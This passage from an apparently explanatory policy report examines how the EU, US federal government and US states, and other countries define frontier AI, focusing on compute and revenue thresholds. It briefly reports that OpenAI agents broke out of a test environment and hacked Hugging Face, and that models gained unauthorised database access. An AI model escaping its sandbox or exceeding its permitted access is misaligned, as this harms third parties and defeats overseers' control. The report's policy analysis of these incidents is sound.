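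Outsiders can't repeat the Llama calculation for a model whose developer keeps its size and training data secret, so they would struggle to notice if a provider failed to notify regulators.

 

The reporting duty has a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and suggests this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the duty covers. Enforcement also takes staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the campaign group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

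### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The order required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government, including on the results of safety tests. It defined these models partly by the danger they posed, as Anderljung and colleagues had done, but officials also needed a rule they could apply at once. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions, the reporting requirement would apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

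For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>, so it could have covered some of the specialised biological tools that most definitions of frontier AI leave out. None of the later American laws described here has a similar provision.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had exceeded the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold by January 2025. President Trump revoked the order that month, so its main threshold had probably never applied to a finished model.

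California's Senate Bill 1047 would have put the same compute threshold into state law and added a cost threshold. It defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on more specialised data) would also have qualified if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds.

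As chips improve, a cost threshold becomes more lenient, while more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. At one dollar per 10<sup>18</sup> operations, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million, so thresholds set at those two levels cover the same models. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much compute before reaching the cost threshold.

An earlier draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations "in 2024". This clause accounted for better methods that would let later developers get the same performance from less compute. Naming the year also avoided the ambiguity of the British phrase "today's most advanced models". But a developer would have had to predict benchmark scores to know whether the law applied, and the final bill left the clause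 out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, asking in his veto message whether a law should rely on cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He then asked three academic and policy leaders to help the state develop an approach. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to make both the threshold values and the metrics easy to change.

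Bommasani and colleagues, whose work informed California's next law, defined frontier models simply as the most capable foundation models. One of their examples from March 2025 was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the law would almost certainly not cover. The model has about 32 billion parameters. By the rule of six, a developer would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a model of that size, 33 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

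### SB 53 and the revenue test

California's next law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, which Pistillo and Villalobos had found unclear in Executive Order 14110. SB 53 has no test of danger or relative capability, so developers cannot exempt a model by showing that it is harmless or out of date. The law is therefore much easier to apply than the EU's upper tier, but the state cannot add a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

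A "frontier developer" is anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law can therefore apply before a model is finished. A company that only builds someone else's model into a product is not a frontier developer.

SB 53 then separates developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines affiliates as companies under common control. A laboratory inside a large technology group therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by having little revenue of its own.

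Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists transparency reports about models and regular reporting to the state among the law's other main requirements. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties but must still publish basic information about new frontier models and report serious safety incidents.

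Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and trained the world's most capable model before selling anything would be a frontier developer, but it would not count as a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. An established company above that revenue would have the full set of duties from the start, even for a weaker model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

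California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

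The original act combined the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold with a compute cost of more than $100 million, as SB 1047 had done. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, based this cost on average US market prices for cloud computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips could not have avoided the cost threshold by reporting a low internal cost.

The amended act follows California's wording instead. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines a foundation model much as Stanford does, but also requires that the model be "designed for generality of output". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. The threshold is again $500 million.

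New York widened the definition of a frontier model by removing the cost test, so a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations now counts even if it was cheap to train. But the revenue test narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties. A start-up that spent heavily on compute and earned little would probably have had the full duties under the original act and will now have only the lighter ones.

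The two states' laws still operate differently. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and enforce the act. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Whether the laws regulate models or developers

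All of these laws put duties on companies, but they differ in whether those duties depend only on the model or also on the company's size.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | Significant generality, with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a guide | None | In force |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None | In force |
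| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for mainly biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million, or fine-tuned from such a model | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Foundation model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Foundation model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force from 1 January 2027 |

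The EU bases a company's duties on its model, so a company with ten employees and no income has the same main duties as Google if its model is in the upper tier. California and New York consider both the model and the company's revenue, but revenue matters only if the model meets the legal threshold. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would therefore have no duties under either state's law, however high its revenue, though the EU would presume that its model carried systemic risk.

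In the EU, a company can also have different duties for different models. The provider of one large model and several small ones must evaluate the large one for systemic risk but can treat the others as ordinary general-purpose models. In the two states, the framework describes how the company manages risk across its frontier models, so it is more about the organisation than about any single product.

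### Federal law and pre-emption

The United States had no federal law that defined or regulated frontier models in early December 2026. Several proposals for a federal law would override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the definitions in California and New York remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

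In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it went further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Blocking unsafe models would require a definition of "unsafe", which the state laws avoid because they mainly require companies to publish and report information.

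The states' definitions could survive federal pre-emption. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a leading AI developer's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent state laws into federal law before pre-empting the states. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold might then become the national definition.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

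### The United Kingdom, China, South Korea and India

The British definitions of frontier AI come from policy papers and summit texts. The United Kingdom had no statutory definition in January 2025. At that time, Pistillo and Villalobos thought a planned bill on frontier AI might include a compute threshold.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public, whatever the size of the model behind them. In 2024, a group of Chinese scholars proposed a law with special duties for foundation models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters or use, but the proposal had no legal force.

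Of the four, South Korea's approach is the closest to the American one. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold the government sets by decree. The 2025 draft decree set that threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures and created no statutory category for frontier or general-purpose models.

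## Whether training compute picks out the right models

California and New York use training compute to decide which models count as frontier models, and the EU uses it to decide which models it presumes to carry systemic risk. In each case compute is a proxy. Lawmakers worry about danger, which is hard to measure, so they count operations instead. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A model trained with more compute is usually more capable.
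2. A more capable model can usually do more harm.
3. A developer can count compute before it releases a model, and can estimate it before training starts.
4. Only rich companies can afford to cross a high threshold, so the rules leave small developers alone.

All four were reasonable when the Biden administration chose 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023. Of the four, the link between compute and capability has weakened the most since then, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

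### Compute and capability

When a developer keeps its methods the same and uses more compute to train a larger model on more data, the model generally gets better. This pattern made compute attractive to lawmakers. But compute is much less reliable for comparing two models that different companies built in different ways, or that one company built two years apart.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency in training rises about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

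Developers have also changed how they spend compute. After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, they now make more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI dates the recent speed-up in capabilities to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. A legal count of compute can include reinforcement learning, as California's does. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one spent on pretraining, and one cannot tell which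 from the total.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses at run time. A model given an hour to work can solve problems that it would get wrong if given only a minute.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, leaves a bigger gap when counting training compute. Suppose a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token generates a trillion tokens of training text. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> more. Even if a regulator adds the two figures, the total is well below 10<sup>25</sup>, although the stronger model's own training compute may be far above it.

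### Anthropic's disclosure

The best evidence of how far capability has diverged from training compute comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many used considerably fewer. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

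According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic colleague clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. California counts the same stages, so the models seem to fall below the state's threshold.

None of those models counts as a frontier model under California's Senate Bill 53, and none will under New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Neither law would require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it released one of them. Both laws therefore exclude some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026, which a definition of "frontier" should cover first.

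Anthropic probably still has duties under the California law. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's revenue is far above the $500 million that triggers the heavier duties. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If so, Anthropic must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If every Claude model were below the threshold, the company would have no duties under this law, however capable its models were.

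The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> works better. A Claude model would escape the EU's presumption of systemic risk only if its training used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of 10<sup>26</sup>. "Considerably less" could cover a few such models, but the European Commission could still designate them because of their capabilities.

The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements, some of which would let governments monitor every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN argued that if frontier models need less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train them. How soon depends on how quickly efficiency improves.

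### How a fixed threshold ages

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability after *t* years is the original amount divided by 6<sup>*t*</sup>. The table applies this to models exactly at the two thresholds today. The last column assumes a constant price of $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

| Time from now | To match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> today | To match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> today | Cost of matching the 10<sup>26</sup> model |
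|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | $100 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $17 million |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $2.8 million |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $460,000 |

After about 15 months, a developer could match a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations without crossing the European threshold. After three years, matching a model trained today with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take less than half of the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

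These results are sensitive to how fast efficiency rises. If it rose only threefold a year, it would take about 25 months for the 10<sup>26</sup> model's equivalent to drop below 10<sup>25</sup>. The later rows may also be too low because many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves almost nothing at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but cuts the compute needed at 10<sup>25</sup> to a quarter. A start-up with a small budget would then get less than the full sixfold gain.

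Progress appears to have been faster recently than its long-run average. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's measure of it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These figures cannot be converted directly into a rate of efficiency gains, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code and larger training runs could account for part of the fall. Still, a threshold that a legislature reviews once a year could be badly out of date by the time of the review.

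A fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date, and whether a legislature should raise or lower it depends on the threshold's purpose. To keep covering models of a certain ability as training becomes more efficient, the legislature would have to divide the number by six each year, or by 216 over three years. To keep covering only the leading models, it would have to follow the compute used to train them, which could rise despite the efficiency gains.

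The law firm Orrick warns of the opposite problem in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), predicting that cheaper computing and heavy investment will push more models over the threshold and bring in developers whom lawmakers never meant to cover. Both problems can occur at once, and they don't cancel out because they concern different companies. An inefficient developer can cross 10<sup>26</sup> with an unremarkable model while a more efficient one builds a leading model below it.

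### Capability and harm

Evidence that capable models can do harm has grown substantially since governments chose these thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

How much harm a model does also depends on who can use it and for what. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California in 2025, object that training compute doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and adopted. A company might keep one copy of a model behind filters that block dangerous requests and publish the weights of an identical copy. Both copies took the same compute to train, but an attacker can modify only the published one.

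Bommasani and colleagues add that models trained on different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. A threshold chosen for chatbots will therefore be far too high for models of proteins or DNA. The Biden administration's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but the state laws do not.

### Counting before release

Compute has a clear advantage over most other measures because a developer has to budget for a large training run and can therefore tell before it begins whether it will cross a threshold. The developer can then protect the model against theft from the start and keep records of its training data. If a law relied on test results or user numbers, the developer might not learn that it was covered until it was too late to take those precautions.

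The count is harder for anyone else to check. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies that run or monitor data centres may be able to verify it, but a developer that owns its data centres would be checking its own count. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that they are unreliable. A regulator who relied on them could have put some Claude models on the wrong side of California's threshold. Bommasani and colleagues also cite an earlier New York law on AI under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many did nothing to comply.

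### Small developers

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations largely spares small companies for now, because the training run alone would cost about $100 million. California's lawmakers added a revenue test as a further protection. A California Assembly committee first set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million, one of several changes they made to answer the bill's opponents (California Assembly, 2025). In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation praises the law's clear and narrow scope but thinks the definition of a frontier model needs improvement.

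A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is more controversial. In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic circulated in Congress. It treated models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported further objections he made at the end of November. Sacks said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> operations associated with leading models, and that compliance costs could give the best-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals.

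Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure weakened the comparison with 10<sup>27</sup>. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that, so a threshold much above 10<sup>25</sup> would start to miss models from a leading developer. Sacks had a stronger case about the future, since falling prices will bring 10<sup>25</sup> within reach of many start-ups. The burden on them would depend on what the rules required. Notifying a regulator costs little, but months of safety testing could be a serious expense for a company with 20 employees.

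Exempting small developers is not always desirable either. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small entity that built hugely influential models. A rule that exempts companies because they are small or spend little would also exempt future companies like DeepSeek.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a compute threshold should not be used alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find the developers who deserve a closer look. On this view, compute only has to shorten the list of models that someone examines properly, even if it doesn't measure danger.

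This is a good reply, but it supports some thresholds much better than others. In medical screening, which works on the same principle, a false alarm does limited damage because a second test corrects it, but nobody follows up a missed case. A filter should therefore be set low, with light duties for everyone it covers and heavier ones only after a closer review. The EU's upper tier comes fairly close to this, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models from below the threshold. California does not review models more closely on either side of its threshold.

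An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to the California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology.

Other proposals try to close loopholes in how compute is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to increase capability without a matching rise in the compute that a law counts: fine-tuning a model, reusing an existing one, expanding a smaller one into a larger one, and using more computation at run time. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of the compute used in distillation. A regulator could also count the training compute of the model that generated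 the data, but then a small company that fine-tuned its product on a few thousand chatbot answers might have to count all the compute used to train a frontier model.

Counting training compute more accurately can't account for efficiency gains, because a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Lawmakers dropped a clause from SB 1047 that would have allowed for these gains by comparing a model's expected performance with that of a 2024 model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a 2026 model trained with about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have met that test. Any replacement for the clause would still require developers to predict performance.

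### Thresholds based on tests

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a measure that fits the purpose of a rule. If the purpose is to prevent cyber attacks, the natural measure is how well a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. They compare this to American limits on lead in children's products, where a laboratory tests the product itself.

Tests of AI models are much less settled than a lead test, which gives a number that any competent laboratory can reproduce. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which AI tests regulators can trust. The results are also available only once the model exists. And a test can find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, so a model might pass every test and still be able to do something harmful.

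Pretraining loss might avoid some of the delay, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki meant the limits to pace development, but a legislature could also use loss to define which models a law covers.

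Pretraining loss would be a poor definition on its own. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but very different abilities. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the metric. They give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would score badly at predicting ordinary text and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would do some good alongside other measures.

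A law can also refer directly to the severity of the harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft of Anthropic's federal proposal, which has a similar standard for blocking a model but also counts serious injuries. A standard based on harm closely matches the law's purpose, but someone has to predict the harm, and a high bar can exclude serious events. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

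### Rules for companies

Another option is to regulate the company instead of individual models above a compute threshold. Anthropic would then have the same duties whether a new Claude model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> or 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

Company accounts support this approach. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At one dollar per 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would account for about 1% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other models, and a threshold for single training runs leaves out nearly all of it.

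The experiments matter because they produce the better algorithms that make compute thresholds go out of date. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even while playing down its role in individual models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

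(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Doubling compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37%, and increasing it tenfold nearly triples the rate. These figures rest on assumed exponents, though Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on this exact equation. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on a company's total research compute. Such rules would be very hard to apply, because regulators would have to separate research from serving customers inside a company that uses the same chips for both.

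Bommasani and colleagues caution against thresholds based on headcount or other customary measures of company size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could count as fairly small, while a bank or supermarket chain that was merely trying out AI would count as large.

### Spending, users and combinations

A threshold based on training cost has many of the flaws of a compute threshold, and costs are harder to compare because developers pay different prices. The number of users is a better guide to how many people a fault would affect. The EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider user numbers when it designates a model. But developers of open-weight models often don't know how many people use them. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no outside users, though it could still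 be stolen or act against its operators' intentions.

Bommasani and colleagues compare measures partly by when a developer can know the result and whether outsiders can check it. The table uses these two criteria and adds the main kind of model or company each measure would miss.

| Measure | When the developer knows | Whether outsiders can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through data-centre operators | Efficient models |
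| Tests of dangerous capabilities | After training | Yes, with access to the model | Dangers without a good test |
| Company revenue | Before training | Usually, from accounts | Strong models from small companies |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | With difficulty | Models that were cheap to train |
| Number of users | After release | With difficulty for open-weight models | Models used only inside a company |

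Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single measure is adequate and point to the AI Act as a law that combines several. How a law combines measures matters as much as which ones it uses. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with high compute *and* high revenue. Adding the revenue test spares start-ups, but it can't bring in an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold. The EU puts a model in its upper tier if it exceeds the compute threshold *or* if the Commission finds it equally capable, so the Commission can add a model that the threshold missed. This gives developers less certainty, because they can't rule out designation just by calculating their training compute.

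California will soon have to decide whether to keep its compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The Department of Technology owes the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The choice may matter more than it did in 2025, because in November *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. According to the factors the department must consider, listed on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it should prefer definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. This favours compute over tests. But the definition is also supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the current threshold leaves some of them out. The simplest fix would be to lower it to 10<sup>25</sup>, in line with the EU. If efficiency keeps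 rising sixfold a year, that would offset about 15 months of progress.

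## How civil society groups define and dispute the term

Lawmakers and companies disagree about how to define the most capable models, but they mostly agree that those models need a category of their own. Civil society groups are more divided. Some use "frontier AI", while others prefer a broader term or think the phrase does harm. Overlapping vocabulary adds to the disagreement. When the public commented on the report Bommasani and colleagues wrote for California, most comments about definitions showed confusion over terms such as "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can).

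### Foundation models and general-purpose AI

In *What is a foundation model?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how data and AI affect society, used "foundation model" as its main term and treated "general-purpose AI" as a near-synonym. It listed "frontier model" among "more contested terms", next to AGI, partly because of the term's origins and partly because nobody had agreed how to tell whether a model was at the frontier. The institute also noted that training compute might not remain the usual stand-in as training became more efficient, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests it was right.

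The institute's main reason for singling out foundation models is that other companies build on them, so one error can spread to many products. In *Under the radar?* (2024), it warned of cascading failures if hundreds of applications depended on a single model. The models that raise this concern may not be the most capable ones. Suppose 300 tutoring and customer service products run on a cheap model from 2024, while only a few researchers can use the best model of 2026. The older model is no longer at the frontier, but a fault in it would affect far more people.

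The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the largest technology companies, preferred the term "general-purpose AI" and wanted EU law to interpret it very broadly. In April 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the institute led a policy brief signed by over 50 organisations and individuals, according to its announcement, *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. The European Commission's first draft had attached most duties to high-risk uses, so developers of general-purpose models, which have no fixed use, would have escaped those duties.

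The signed brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should have duties of their own because they choose the training data and the design. Companies that build on a model usually can't inspect either. The brief also opposes a proposal that would have let developers avoid responsibility by adding a disclaimer against high-risk uses.

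They warned against a definition that covered only chatbots and image generators, and wanted it to include translation, facial analysis, speech recognition and even complicated statistical models that a government could use to allocate welfare benefits. They judged a model by whether people could adapt it to various high-risk uses, however advanced it was. The EU accepted that developers should have duties but chose a narrower category, which leaves out models that only transcribe speech.

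The terms a group uses are a poor guide to its priorities. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from advanced AI, but it too used the term "general purpose AI" during the same negotiations. Its *AI Act Trilogues* (2023) recommended that the law treat foundation models and generative AI as types of general-purpose AI.

### Groups that accept "frontier AI"

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research non-profit, accepted the British hosts' term a few days before the Bletchley Park summit. In *Policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) counted a model as frontier AI only if it met both the UK government's test of relative capability and Anderljung and colleagues' test of potential danger.

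They concluded that neither of the models publicly available through ChatGPT was frontier AI by this standard. An early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI kept in-house did qualify, because OpenAI had reported that the model would explain how to build a bomb or make dangerous chemicals. The UK government, which hosted the summit, counted the models behind ChatGPT as frontier AI, so it disagreed with a supportive outside group about whether the summit's subject included ChatGPT.

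On the Gradient Institute's reading, a developer can take a model out of the frontier category by making it safer. That is a useful incentive, but it assumes that the safety measures hold. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that users often get a "filtered" model. If someone steals the unfiltered version or gets around the filters, the danger returns. Outsiders also couldn't test the in-house version of GPT-4, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

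Caetano and Simpson-Young accepted that bias, discrimination and job losses were outside the summit's scope. But like the summit's critics, they worried that leading developers might steer it in a way that protected their market position and spared them responsibility for harm. They wanted legal liability to feature prominently in the discussions.

Other people who find the term useful don't want policy to cover only frontier AI. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on an effective altruism forum, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment and warns that AI governance should not focus only on those. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also wants governments to manage risks from both frontier and non-frontier AI.

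AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, objects more to the attention that very large models get than to any particular name for them. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written after the summit, Müller and Spielkamp criticised the plan to spend billions on ever larger models that use huge amounts of energy and water and mainly benefit a few companies. They would rather fund targeted tools that serve the public and use fewer resources. Training compute is a much better measure of resource use than of danger, because the energy used in training depends directly on the amount of computation.

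In a September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch took long-term risks seriously and said that highly capable models already needed urgent governance. But it objected to the "outsized attention" that AGI and superintelligence receive. A law on frontier models could fit this position if lawmakers based it on what current models do.

### Where the phrase came from

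Critics sometimes say the AI industry invented the phrase "frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined it and that the British government had let the industry set the summit's agenda. Brigitte Nerlich (2023) looked into the phrase's history in *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog.

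Nerlich began with the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives "frontier" as an adjective for cutting-edge research. Its first example, from 1955, is about guided missiles. Nerlich also searched the news database Nexis and found "frontier AI" from around 2018, quite often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted researchers to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article Nerlich found was a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese authors, who were hopeful about frontier AI but also wanted ethical rules for it.

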